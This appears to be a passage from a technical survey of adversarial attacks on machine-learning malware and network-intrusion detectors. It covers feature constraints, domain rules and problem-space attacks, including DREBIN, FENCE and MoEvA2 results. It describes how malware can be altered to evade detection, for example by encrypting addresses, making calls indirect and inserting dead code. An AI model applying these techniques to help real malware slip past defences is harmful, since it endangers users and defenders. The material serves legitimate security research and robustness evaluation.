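Demontis and colleagues rule out removing a permission or an intent filter, because the app would lose some of its functions. An attacker can rename some app components, but has to change the name consistently in the code and leave the app's entry points unchanged. The attacker has more freedom in the code, where an app can store a network address in encrypted form and decrypt it when it runs, so that the extractor no longer finds it. Hiding a call to a system function is riskier, because the extra code may contain suspicious calls of its own and a single mistake can stop the app from working. They conclude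 that changing many features without damaging the malware may be very difficult.

They combine these rules with five levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker doesn't alter the malware at all. At the next, the attacker runs it through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles code to protect it from copying, without knowing anything about the detector. In a mimicry attack, the attacker knows the features and has a collection of apps, and estimates the weight of feature j as

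ŵ_j = p(x_j = 1 | malware) − p(x_j = 1 | benign)

The attacker then removes features that are more common in malware and adds ones that are more common in harmless apps, as far as the rules allow. An attacker with limited knowledge also knows the learning algorithm and can train a substitute detector. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the real weights. The permitted set is the same for all three, but an attacker with better estimates of the weights evades detection with fewer changes.

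Demontis and colleagues built a defence on the difficulty of making many changes. If K flips turn x into x′, a linear score f can fall by at most K times the largest weight:

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ K · max_j |w_j|

An attacker who starts from a score s therefore needs at least s / max_j |w_j| flips. For the seven-feature detector, this is 3.3 / 2 = 1.65, so at least two flips. The Sec-SVM detector limits the size of each weight during training, which spreads the evidence over more features. Each feature can have its own limit, depending on how the attacker can manipulate it. The drawback is that the detector relies on many features, some of them redundant, instead of a few informative ones.

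*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) gives more detailed rules. StratDef is a defence that holds several models and usually picks one at random to answer each query. To test it, Rashid and Such decided for each family of DREBIN features whether an attacker could add or remove them. The last column shows how often each family appeared among the changes in their adversarial examples.

| Family | Rashid and Such: add | Rashid and Such: remove | Demontis and colleagues: remove | Share of changes |
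|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | yes | no | no | 0.1% |
| Requested permissions | yes | no | no | 1% |
| App components | yes | yes | no | 41.4% |
| Filtered intents | yes | no | no | 1.8% |
| Restricted API calls | yes | yes | yes | 0.5% |
| Used permissions | no | no | yes | 0% |
| Suspicious API calls | yes | yes | yes | 0.5% |
| Network addresses | yes | yes | yes | 54.7% |

The two sets of rules differ on app components, which make up about 40 percent of all DREBIN features. Rashid and Such allow components to be removed as long as the new names are consistent. Demontis and colleagues also recognize this possibility, but they consider it hard to automate and do not let their stronger attacker use it. The rules differ less on used permissions. Demontis and colleagues include them in their general rule for code features, while Rashid and Such keep them fixed because their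 values depend on other feature families.

App components and network addresses account for 96 percent of the changes, but they also make up about 97 percent of the full DREBIN feature list. An attack that chose features at random would produce much the same distribution, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show that they are the best targets.

Rashid and Such enforce their rules only after the attack finishes. They run standard unrestricted attacks, round the results to zeros and ones, reverse every forbidden change, and keep the vector if it still fools the model. This makes the attacks look weaker than they could be. On the seven-feature detector, an unrestricted attack might clear features 1 and 2 and stop at a score of −0.2. If only feature 3 may be cleared, the repair undoes both changes, the score returns to 3.3, and the researcher discards the attempt without ever testing the attack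 that clears feature 3 and adds two others.

The repair is also weak evidence that an app would work. Rashid and Such describe it as a lower bound on preserved functionality and do not build any apps. A vector that passes contains no forbidden changes, but the table sets its rules for whole families of features. For example, it applies the same rule to every network address, whether or not the app needs it.

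For comparison, Rashid and Such used a Windows dataset in which the attacker could only add features. Against the strongest attacks, the best version of StratDef was 52.6 percent accurate on Android and 100 percent accurate on Windows. They think accuracy was lower on Android probably because removals gave the attacker more options. The two datasets also differ in their features, programs and size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of removals. Undefended models did only slightly better on Windows than on Android, where a neural network was 7 percent accurate and a support vector machine 2 percent. Adding features was evidently enough to defeat most of the undefended models on Windows.

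### Lower counts in rebuilt apps

Altered apps would be better evidence that removals are possible. In *EAGLE* (2023), Shu and Yan attacked Android malware detectors that use count features, which record how many times something occurs instead of only whether it does. They disassembled malicious apps, raised some counts, lowered others and rebuilt the apps. The attacker sees the detector's malice score but not its parameters, and finds the features that contribute most to the malicious label with LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it.

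Shu and Yan tested four kinds of feature. The attack may only add permissions, which are binary. It may add or remove the other three: pairs of consecutive instructions, calls to system functions, and patterns in the graph of calls between functions.

Shu and Yan lower the count of an instruction pair by placing an instruction that does nothing between the two. They lower the count of a system call by making the call indirectly, so that the extractor doesn't recognise it. For the call graph, they give a function extra code that never runs, which changes the pattern that the extractor computes. Each change lowers a count in the feature vector without removing any of the program's original operations, which weakens the main argument for the add-only constraint.

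The extractor also helps determine which features an attacker can clear. Demontis and colleagues expected indirect calls to leave most DREBIN features unchanged, because the names of the system functions stay readable in the code. The same technique lowers Shu and Yan's counts, probably because their extractor counts the calls themselves.

Shu and Yan attacked random forests and neural networks with 253 malware samples from one collection and 630 from another. Evasion rates ranged from 92.4 to 100 percent. Shu and Yan don't report how many of these evasions required lowering a count. Attacks on the permission detectors, which could only add permissions, succeeded in 97.6 to 100 percent of cases, as often as attacks on the other detectors. In a separate comparison, adding randomly chosen permissions evaded the permission detectors for all but 10 samples, whose code could not be rebuilt. The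 experiment shows that an attacker can lower some counts in rebuilt apps, but it doesn't show that doing so made evasion more likely.

The results are also only indirect evidence about binary features. Reducing a count from 12 to 3 may fool a detector that uses counts, but the corresponding bit stays at 1 until the attacker hides every occurrence. Shu and Yan's tool can make only some kinds of call indirect, so it can lower many counts that it can't bring to zero.

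The rebuilt apps may no longer have worked as malware. Shu and Yan's EAGLE procedure ends with a test run on an emulated Android device, but Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, credit it only with checking that the altered app could be repackaged, although they expect a high share of its apps to keep working. They argue that such basic checks lead researchers to overestimate success rates, because an app can install and start without carrying out its original malicious behaviour. They also found that ADE, a 2020 attack that adds and hides many kinds of feature, frequently breaks apps. Hiding features is therefore possible, but a poor implementation can stop the malware from working.

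### Comparing additions and removals

Podschwadt and Takabi tested Stokes and colleagues' six strategies alongside the add-only attacks. They included removals only for completeness. They accept that an attacker might re-implement malicious behaviour, but think this would take far more effort than adding features.

They trained one neural network on the 500 DREBIN features most useful for classification. They trained a second on 398 apps, half of them malicious, described by 330 permission features. The table gives the percentage of malware labelled benign. The last column shows the permission network after adversarial training with dFGSM, one of the add-only searches.

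| Attack | DREBIN, 500 features | Permissions | Permissions, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| Add | 32.8 | 100.0 | 27.5 |
| Remove | 25.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Alternate | 27.0 | 100.0 | 25.5 |
| Add at random | 6.0 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| Remove at random | 24.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Alternate at random | 18.1 | 96.1 | 25.5 |
| dFGSM | 15.0 | 100.0 | 7.8 |
| rFGSM | 15.0 | 100.0 | 7.8 |
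| BGA | 5.6 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| BCA | 12.7 | 13.7 | 3.9 |
| MalGAN | 0.0 | 77.1 | 62.5 |

The "Add" strategy is the same as Grosse and colleagues' attack. On DREBIN, it gets 32.8 percent of the malware past the network, compared with 25.4 percent for removing and 27.0 percent for alternating. These figures include the 5.6 percent that the network missed without any attack. Of the malware the network originally detected, adding gets about 29 percent past it, removing about 21 percent, and alternating about 23 percent.

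A two-directional attacker keeps every add-only option, so with the same flip budget the best two-directional attack must succeed at least as often as the best add-only attack. On this network, it would evade detection for at least 32.8 percent of the malware. The alternating search reached only 27.0 percent because it missed some of the solutions, so its lower rate isn't evidence that removals don't help the attacker much.

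The search may fall short because it must alternate between additions and removals, even when another addition would help more. Its reliance on derivatives, which can be misleading in a nonlinear network, may also contribute. The seven-feature example shows how alternating can fail. If only feature 3 may be cleared, an alternating search clears it, adds the widget and then has nothing left to remove. If it stops there, the score is 0.8 and the attack fails, although adding the advertising library would complete it.

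Removing features at random works almost as well as removing the strongest ones (24.7 percent against 25.4), while adding features at random works hardly better than no attack. This is probably because an app has only a few of the 500 features. A removal attack can soon clear most of those that point to malware, in any order, whereas a random addition is unlikely to hit one of the few useful features among the hundreds that are absent. If this is right, removal succeeds less often than addition on DREBIN because the attack runs out of features to remove, not because removal would be difficult in a real app. Removing most of an app's suspicious features might also mean that it is no longer malware.

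Stokes and colleagues found the opposite, ranking removal above addition. Their network used 100 times as many features, which described behaviour instead of static content. Neither experiment altered any working malware, so neither ranking is evidence of which changes an attacker could make to it.

Adversarial training with additions cut the success of the "Add" attack on the permission network from 100 to 27.5 percent but left the success of removal at 100 percent. The network had never trained on malware with a feature missing. The attack that alternated additions and removals succeeded in only 25.5 percent of cases, even though an attacker with the same freedom could have evaded the network every time by only removing features. The difference between 27.5 and 25.5 percent is about one app, because the test set contained only about 50 malicious apps.

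Podschwadt and Takabi report that adversarial training improved robustness against every attack within their threat model, which excludes the removal attacks. There is a good case for excluding the removal of requested permissions, since Demontis et al. and Rashid and Such both forbid it. But both allow the attacker to remove network addresses, so excluding those removals would hide a weakness that an attacker might be able to use.

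## Rules that tie features together

In many kinds of data, the value of one feature limits the values of others, so two changes that are each possible alone can be impossible together. Rules that apply to each feature separately would still allow the attacker to combine them.

In network flow data, the protocol limits which values other features can take. A flow summarizes one connection between two computers, giving its protocol, destination port, duration, and packet and byte counts. Detectors use these summaries to find infected machines. TCP, the protocol behind much web traffic, marks its packets with flags that open and close a connection, while UDP, a simpler protocol, has no such flags. A record of a UDP flow with TCP flags therefore describes traffic that could not occur. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a record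 poses no risk because a defender could discard it.

Attacks designed for images often produce impossible records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied one to network flows with a State feature, which categorizes the connection's condition. The attack treated the category as a number and raised it as high as 247,739. A version constrained by the data's rules produced valid states and took little extra time.

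### Kinds of domain constraint

A domain constraint is a relation between features that every real object satisfies. Most of those in the literature have one of these forms:

| Kind | Formula | Example from network flows |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | x_a ≤ x_b | a flow with a TCP flag uses TCP |
| One of many | Σ_i x_i = 1 | a flow uses exactly one protocol |
| Inequality | x_bytes ≤ 1500 · x_packets | no packet is larger than 1,500 bytes |
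| Computed value | x_average = x_total / x_number | average bytes per connection |

For binary features, x_a ≤ x_b is equivalent to "a implies b", because both fail only when a is present and b is absent. In DREBIN, for example, a used permission implies the matching requested permission.

A single feature can restrict many others. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, call it a primary feature and write its rule as

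x_k ⇒ (x_1 ∈ Y_1) ∧ (x_2 ∈ Y_2) ∧ … ∧ (x_n ∈ Y_n)

where Y_i is the set of values that feature i may take when the primary feature k is present. They studied NSL-KDD, a standard collection of labelled network connections, with the protocol as the primary feature. A TCP flow can use 112 features, a UDP flow only 27, and a flow of ICMP, the protocol for error and test messages, 29.

These rules force some features to change together. If an attacker switches a UDP flow to FTP, a file transfer service that runs over TCP, the protocol has to change too. Service and protocol are each encoded as a group of bits with exactly one set to 1, so the attacker must flip at least four bits, clearing the old service and protocol and setting the new ones. An attacker who may only add features can't make this change, because each group allows only one 1 and the attacker can't clear the old one.

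Some rules link binary features to counts. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses a Windows malware dataset in which each bit in one group records whether a program imports a particular system function, and another feature gives the total number of imports. The sum of the bits must be less than the total, so an attacker who sets many of them may also have to raise the total.

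If Ω is the set of all such rules, the permitted set becomes

S(x) = { x′ ∈ {0,1}^m : l_j ≤ x′_j ≤ u_j for every j, and x′ satisfies every rule in Ω }

The bounds l_j and u_j are the per-feature limits from the previous section. Adding a rule never enlarges the set, so it never makes the best possible attack stronger.

### One implication in the seven-feature detector

Suppose that in the seven-feature example every advertising library downloads its adverts at run time. Feature 4 then implies feature 7, so x_4 ≤ x_7. As before, the attacker may clear only feature 3 and may add any of the four missing features, which allows 32 vectors. The new constraint rules out the eight that have the library without the download, leaving 24.

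Both of the vectors that evaded the detector are among the eight. The one with three flips cleared feature 3 and added the widget and the library, for a score of −0.2. The library now brings feature 7 with it, and the score rises to 0.6. Together the two features lower the score by only 0.2, compared with 1 for the library alone. The attacker's best option is to clear feature 3 and add all four missing features:

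3.3 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.1

This is above 0, so the three-flip evasion disappears and no other attack replaces it.

The best attack is also harder to find. Ranking single flips by their gains no longer works, because the gain from adding the library depends on whether feature 7 is already present. The search has to consider the two features together.

### FENCE and network traffic

In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) built an attack around such groups, which they call families. At each step, the attack finds the modifiable feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack first changes the family's representative, such as the number of packets sent, and then adjusts the other members to match. If the result is too far from the original, the attack halves the change and tries again. It stops when the classifier outputs "benign" or after a fixed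 number of steps.

They tested it on CTU-13, a collection of traffic from a Czech university network that includes connections made by botnets, groups of infected computers under an attacker's control. Their main detector uses 756 features to describe one minute of a computer's traffic, giving totals, minimums and maximums for 17 ports. The attacker may change 432 of these features, but only by adding traffic, which leaves the botnet's own connections intact.

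Adding a connection changes several features at once. The totals for packets, bytes and duration rise. The minimum falls if the new connection is smaller than all earlier ones on that port, and the maximum rises if it is larger. The number of bytes must also be consistent with the number of packets. In one published example, the added connection has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, so its byte count must be 112,404, and each packet is below the 1,500-byte limit.

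The attack evaded the detector for 99 percent of the malicious samples at a Euclidean distance of 16. At distances above 10, no successful attack needed more than 12 new connections. Two baseline attacks that chose features at random did poorly. A simpler detector that classified single connections was evaded in every case at a distance of 2, but it was weak even before any attack, with an F1 score of 0.70 compared with 0.97 for the main detector.

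These results show that an attacker can obey hundreds of dependencies and still have many ways to change the input. The results also depend on what Chernikova and Oprea count as feasible. They took the permitted ranges for duration from the training data, and their attack produces log records rather than a recording of live traffic.

### Penalties, repair and evolution

FENCE needs an update procedure for each family, which someone has to write for each new application. Simonetto and colleagues wanted a method that needs only a list of the rules. Their rule language covers comparisons between arithmetic expressions, joined by "and" and "or", and each rule translates automatically into a penalty that is 0 if a vector satisfies the rule and positive if it doesn't:

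| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| ω₁ and ω₂ | sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | smaller of the two penalties |

The rule "4 implies 7" has the penalty max(0, x_4 − x_7), which is 1 for an app with the library but not the download and 0 for every other app.

Their first attack, C-PGD, adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. PGD takes repeated small steps that increase the classifier's loss and pulls the result back whenever it strays too far from the original. C-PGD subtracts the penalties from the loss and looks for the change δ that solves

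max_δ [ L(x + δ) − Σ_ω penalty(x + δ, ω) ]

within a distance limit. Some penalties don't suit gradient methods, because following their slope can lead to a dead end. C-PGD leaves these out of the formula and repairs the affected features directly after each step.

The second attack, MoEvA2, uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. It starts with many copies of the original, which satisfies all the rules because it came from a real object. In each generation, it combines pairs of vectors, changes some features at random and keeps the vectors that do best on three goals: a low malice score, a small distance from the original and a total penalty of zero.

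Simonetto and colleagues compared these attacks with plain PGD and with PGD followed by a solver that looks for a nearby vector satisfying the rules. The table gives results for two neural networks, one trained on CTU-13 and one on loan applications. The loan data has rules such as the formula for a monthly instalment I on a loan of L over T months at interest rate R:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

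The columns show the percentage of originals for which each attack found a vector that obeyed the rules within the distance limit, one that fooled the network, and one that did both.

| Data | Attack | Obeys rules | Fools network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| Loans | PGD + solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
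| CTU-13 | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| CTU-13 | PGD + solver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CTU-13 | C-PGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| CTU-13 | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

On CTU-13, every example PGD produced fooled the network, but none satisfied the rules. The solver repaired all of them, and the network then classified every one correctly. MoEvA2 evaded the network every time under the same rules, so testing only with PGD and the solver would have wrongly suggested that the network was completely robust. According to Simonetto and colleagues, C-PGD failed on this data because its 360 separate penalties conflicted during the search.

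MoEvA2 did less well against random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. It succeeded for 41.51 percent of loans, 39.30 percent of Windows malware, 31.89 percent of phishing addresses and 5.41 percent of botnet traffic. For every malware sample it found some vectors that obeyed the rules and some that fooled the model, but for most samples it found none that did both. On the botnet data, the same attack succeeded every time against the neural network under identical rules, so the rules can't explain the random forest's resistance. Either the random forest is more robust or MoEvA2 is worse at finding adversarial examples against it.

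Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding rules as a defence. They took pairs of important features and created a new bit for each pair, set to 1 if exactly one of the two features is at or above its average value. The attacker has to keep this bit consistent with the two features. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48 to 80.43 percent on the loan network and from 100 percent to zero on the CTU-13 network.

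This defence is probably weaker than it looks. The extractor calculates the new bit from features it already has, so every real object satisfies the new rule and the attacker can still use any of them. The lower success rates could come from the retrained models or from the difficulty of keeping the extra bits consistent during the search. An attack that recalculated the bits after each change would avoid that difficulty.

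### Newer attacks and benchmarks

*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) divides network flow features into those the attacker changes, those that a formula computes from them, and those that stay fixed. The attack recomputes the second group after each change to the first. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier rules for network flows for leaving out the exact mathematical relations between features.

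Other attacks refine penalties, search and repair for tabular data (records with a fixed set of columns, such as loan applications). *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD, a later gradient attack with penalties, and CAA, which combines CAPGD with evolutionary search. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adjusts the weight of each penalty during the attack and reports gains in success rate of 2.9 to 47.9 percent over the strongest earlier method. CaFA, described in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), learns from the data which combinations of values never occur, then uses a logic solver to move altered records away from them.

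Shared benchmarks now make these attacks easier to compare. TabularBench provides datasets with written rules, attacks that satisfy those rules, and a leaderboard of models. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that assess financial risk, describes TabularBench as its closest general-purpose equivalent.

Even the newer attacks don't always obey the rules exactly. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) tested several on TabularBench's loan data and measured the sum of squared violations across six rules. It reports that its method fooled the network as often as CAPGD, but with much smaller violations. A small violation may be a harmless rounding error in a monthly instalment, but a rule that one bit implies another is either satisfied or broken, and a vector that breaks it describes an impossible object.

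Many studies still leave out rules that tie features together. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies. Of these, 38 enforced structural limits such as valid ranges and categories, and 33 restricted which features the attacker could change. Only 13 did both and also enforced relations between features.

### Learning the rules from data

Simonetto and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, which takes expert knowledge and becomes impractical for data with thousands of features. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues instead inferred the rules from examples, using an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that an example breaks.

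With two binary features, the possible rules are

(x₁ ∨ x₂), (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". If the data contains only the vectors [0,0] and [1,1], the first vector breaks the first rule and the second breaks the last. The two rules that remain state that each feature implies the other.

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore used only 11 of the 41 features in NSL-KDD, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77 to 70 percent, and 10 of the 48 features in a dataset of phishing websites. They learned 5,330 rules from NSL-KDD and 1,995 from the phishing dataset. They chose the most permissive version of the algorithm to model the least restricted attacker.

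Sheatsley and colleagues then ran PGD and found that up to 82 percent of its adversarial examples broke the learned rules. They used a logic solver to try to repair these examples by changing at most 20 percent of the features. On the phishing data, repair restored as much as 34 percent of the model's accuracy, and they concluded that domain constraints make a model more robust.

The 34 percent figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Sheatsley and colleagues counted every example that the solver could not repair as correctly classified, including about 40 percent of PGD's phishing examples. The solver could change only two of the ten features, so a failed repair shows only that no valid vector exists within that limit. The attacker might still be able to evade the model. The researchers' own attack, which changes one feature at a time, broke the rules much less often than PGD, and the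 solver could repair nearly all of its examples.

Sheatsley and colleagues' 2020 experiment had suggested the opposite, and they concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. Their attack checked the rules at every step. If it changed a flow's service, it switched the protocol and cleared any features that the new protocol doesn't allow. The attack made more than 95 percent of the flows it targeted look benign, about as high a rate as on images, and in one run it changed about four features on average.

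How each attack handled the rules probably explains much of the difference, since on CTU-13, too, repair failed where a search within the rules succeeded. But Sheatsley and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they enforced the rules at every step in preliminary tests, some inputs were confined to small "archipelagos" of valid vectors. The data also differed. NSL-KDD had 11 features in the 2021 work and 123 in the 2020 work, where each category became a separate bit, and more features give the attacker more ways around a rule.

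The 2020 attack may also have been allowed to change too much. One of its most common changes was to set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because flows using IRC in the data were mostly harmless. The changed flow is valid but may no longer carry out the original attack. Domain constraints don't prevent this, because they only describe which flows can exist, and harmless flows satisfy them too. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues added a separate requirement that each feature stay within the range observed for the same type of attack.

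### Rules that are false or missing

Learned rules can forbid valid combinations or allow invalid ones. If a valid combination never appears in the data, the algorithm forbids it. Sheatsley and colleagues measured this error by learning rules from the training data alone and applying them to real test records. The rules wrongly rejected 1.7 percent of the NSL-KDD records and 0.45 percent of the phishing records.

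These percentages are small, but they describe ordinary records, and an attacker can deliberately look for unusual ones. In the seven-feature example, the algorithm would learn "4 implies 7" from any collection in which every app with an advertising library also downloads content. The rule is false if one library stores its adverts inside the app. An attacker who uses that library can make the three-flip change and score −0.2, but anyone testing the detector with the learned rule would conclude that this malware can't evade it.

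Some learned rules describe typical behavior rather than hard limits. In one NSL-KDD rule, connections that failed while opening went to many different destinations. Sheatsley and colleagues found that nearly all of these connections came from attackers scanning a network for available services, and they regard this as a sign that the algorithm learns meaningful rules. But the rule describes how those attackers behaved, and another attacker need not do the same.

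Rules can also be missing. The 2021 method sorts continuous values such as packet rates into a few ranges before learning, so it can't express an exact relation such as an average equal to a total divided by a count. No method can learn a relation that involves something the features don't record, such as whether a flow still delivers its malicious content. Missing rules let the attacker use impossible vectors, which makes the detector look weaker than it is, while false rules make it look stronger. A test with learned rules can contain both errors, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which has the larger effect.

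### Dependencies between Android features

Checking every possible rule is infeasible for DREBIN, so Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, measured how strongly pairs of the 10,000 most common features correlate. They grouped each feature with the primary feature to which it had the strongest chain of correlations.

They used these groups to change the detector's input, not to restrict the attacker. Each group A_i becomes a single new bit, which is 1 if

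σ( Σ_{j ∈ A_i} w_j x_j ) > θ

Here w_j measures how closely feature j is tied to its group, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and θ is a threshold. Since σ increases with its input, the condition is a weighted vote that requires enough members of the group to be present. Adding one feature usually leaves the new bit unchanged.

Bostani and colleagues compared this detector with three others: the original DREBIN, the Sec-SVM detector of Demontis and colleagues, and a version of DREBIN that uses only the 500 most influential features. They attacked each with two methods that alter real apps. The table shows the percentage of malware that each detector caught:

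| Detector | No attack | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DREBIN | 87.2 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0 | 6.6 | 31.9 |
| 500 selected features | 79.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| Feature groups | 77.5 | 13.8 | 87.0 |

The grouped detector did best under both attacks. The white-box attacker had to add an average of 86 features to evade it, compared with 9 for the original detector. The grouped detector still missed 86.2 percent of the malware in the white-box attack. Without an attack, it caught about 10 percentage points less malware than the original.

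It is less clear whether the groups capture real dependencies. One example group contains three network addresses belonging to the Chinese companies Alibaba and Taobao, three app screens and a permission. Bostani and colleagues think this group relates to what the apps do. But the features could just as well occur together because many apps include the same piece of code, and another app could have only one of them. Any grouping that combines several features by vote would make adding a single feature less effective, and none of the four detectors used randomly formed groups for comparison.

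Bostani and colleagues acknowledge that groups learned from data need regular updates as malware changes. An earlier paper, *Level Up with RealAEs* (Bostani, 2022), reports that learned dependencies help distinguish adversarial examples that real apps can produce from those they can't.

Even if the list of rules between features is complete and correct, a vector that satisfies them may not correspond to any real object. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) acknowledges this for network flows. Its simulated attacker changes only features the sender controls, and a final step recomputes the values that depend on them, but the paper does not claim that an attacker could produce every resulting vector by editing real packets.

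## Counting only changes made to working objects

To close this gap, Pierazzi and colleagues count an evasion only if the attacker has a real object that gets past the detector and still does what the original did. On this view, a vector that the detector labels benign is at most a reason to look for such an object.

The permitted set then depends on the object z, not only on its vector x:

S(z) = { φ(T(z)) : the attacker can carry out T, and T(z) still works }

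Here T is a sequence of changes, T(z) is the altered object and φ is the feature extractor. Two apps with the same feature vector x can have different permitted sets. One may contain a network address only in code that never runs, while the other needs the same address to receive its instructions. Deleting the address would break only the second app, and no rule based on x alone can distinguish them.

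### From a vector back to an object

Image classifiers, like DREBIN's extractor, have no inverse, but an attacker doesn't need one for images. The network computes its internal features from the pixels with smooth functions, so the attacker can calculate how changing each pixel affects the output and adjust the pixels directly.

DREBIN's extractor sets a feature to 1 only if the whole text string is present in the app, and to 0 otherwise. An incomplete permission request, for example, is an error in the manifest rather than a weaker request. Because the extractor isn't smooth, the attacker can't use derivatives to find which edit to the app will change which bit, and has to search among the edits themselves.

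Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two ways to search for changes to a working object. A problem-driven search alters the object more or less at random, observes how the detector responds and builds on the alterations that help. A gradient-driven search uses the gradient in feature space to pick a feature, then chooses an edit known to change roughly that feature. Some attacks combine the two.

### Four requirements for a real attack

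Anyone who designs an attack on real objects should, according to Pierazzi and colleagues, state four constraints in advance:

| Requirement | Condition on the altered object T(z) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | every step of T belongs to a set 𝒯 of changes that the attacker can automate | the attacker can add code but not remove it |
| Preserved semantics | z and T(z) behave alike on every test in a suite Υ | the same input gives the same output |
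| Plausibility | T(z) passes every check in a set Π, usually made by a person | the code looks like a developer's work |
| Robustness to preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A in a set Λ | deleting unused code changes nothing |

Γ denotes all four constraints together. The vector rules Ω from the previous sections follow from Γ. For example, if the attacker can only add code, the add-only constraint may be a reasonable summary in feature space. But some parts of Γ have no counterpart there. A DREBIN vector doesn't record an app's size, so a rule against suspiciously large apps can apply only to the app itself.

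The condition for preprocessing is stricter than its purpose requires. An attack still works after cleaning if the cleaned app evades the detector, even if cleaning removed something. Taken literally, the equation would also fail for any attack on malware that already contained unused code.

### Side-effect features

An edit aimed at one feature often changes others. If an attacker adds a call to a system function, the call may need valid parameters and other code to supply them, and that code has features too. Features that change only because the altered object has to satisfy Γ are side-effect features. If δ is the change the attacker intended, the result is

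φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η is the side-effect feature vector. The rule "4 implies 7" in the seven-feature detector describes a side effect known in advance, but the attacker often discovers η only after making the edit.

Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, because they depend on what the program needs rather than on the gradient. For example, the malware with only features 1 and 3 scores 1.8. Adding the home-screen widget lowers the score to 0.3, so the detector still flags the app. If the widget's code also declares the camera, the score drops to −0.2 and the attack succeeds. If the code reads the device identifier instead, feature 2 adds 1.5 and the score returns to 1.8.

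The same edit can also have different side effects in different programs. The malware with features 1, 2 and 3 already reads the device identifier, so adding the second piece of widget code to it changes only feature 5. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that when the extractor is neither invertible nor differentiable, an attacker generally can't calculate the exact effect of η in advance.

### When a real attack exists

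Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results that connect attacks on vectors with attacks on objects. Let f be the detector's score, where a negative score means benign.

The first is a necessary condition. A real attack on z exists only if some change δ allowed by Ω gives f(x + δ) < 0. Suppose a valid sequence T evades the detector. Its effects on the features, including side effects, add up to a total change δ†. Since T satisfies Γ, which is at least as strict as Ω, δ† satisfies Ω and is therefore a successful attack in feature space.

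This is a good reason to keep testing on vectors. If no allowed vector evades the detector, no real object will, and checking vectors takes much less work than building apps. An attacker also can't get a lower detector score with real objects than with allowed vectors, so a vector test is conservative.

Both conclusions depend on Ω allowing every change that the attacker can make. The seven-feature detector resists all 16 add-only versions of the malware with features 1, 2 and 3, but an attacker who can hide the network address may still evade it. An add-only Ω would then be stricter than Γ, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also concerns the best possible change in feature space, so a failed search for an evading vector does not rule out a real attack.

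The other result gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if an evading vector exists and, for every change δ allowed by Ω, the attacker knows a valid sequence T with

φ(T(z)) = x + δ

This condition means that the attacker can produce any allowed vector exactly, with no side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues prove this by having the attacker change the features one at a time until the object matches the evading vector. Images nearly meet the condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but software usually doesn't meet it.

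The two conditions are far apart. An attacker needs to reach only one evading vector, not all the allowed ones, so an attack may exist even where the sufficient condition fails. Pierazzi and colleagues add that if the condition holds for some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those. The manifest entries in Grosse and colleagues' attack are probably close to a group of features that meets the condition.

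### Adding pieces of harmless apps

Pierazzi and colleagues altered Android malware to show that real attacks are practical. Their collection had 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps, all dated 2017 or 2018. They trained two detectors: the original DREBIN support vector machine and Sec-SVM, the version by Demontis and colleagues that spreads the weights over more features. They selected 10,000 features and assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector.

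They split the apps into training and test sets at random, because splitting by date would have mixed the effect of the attack with the tendency of newer malware to escape older detectors. Of the 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The attack started from these detected apps.

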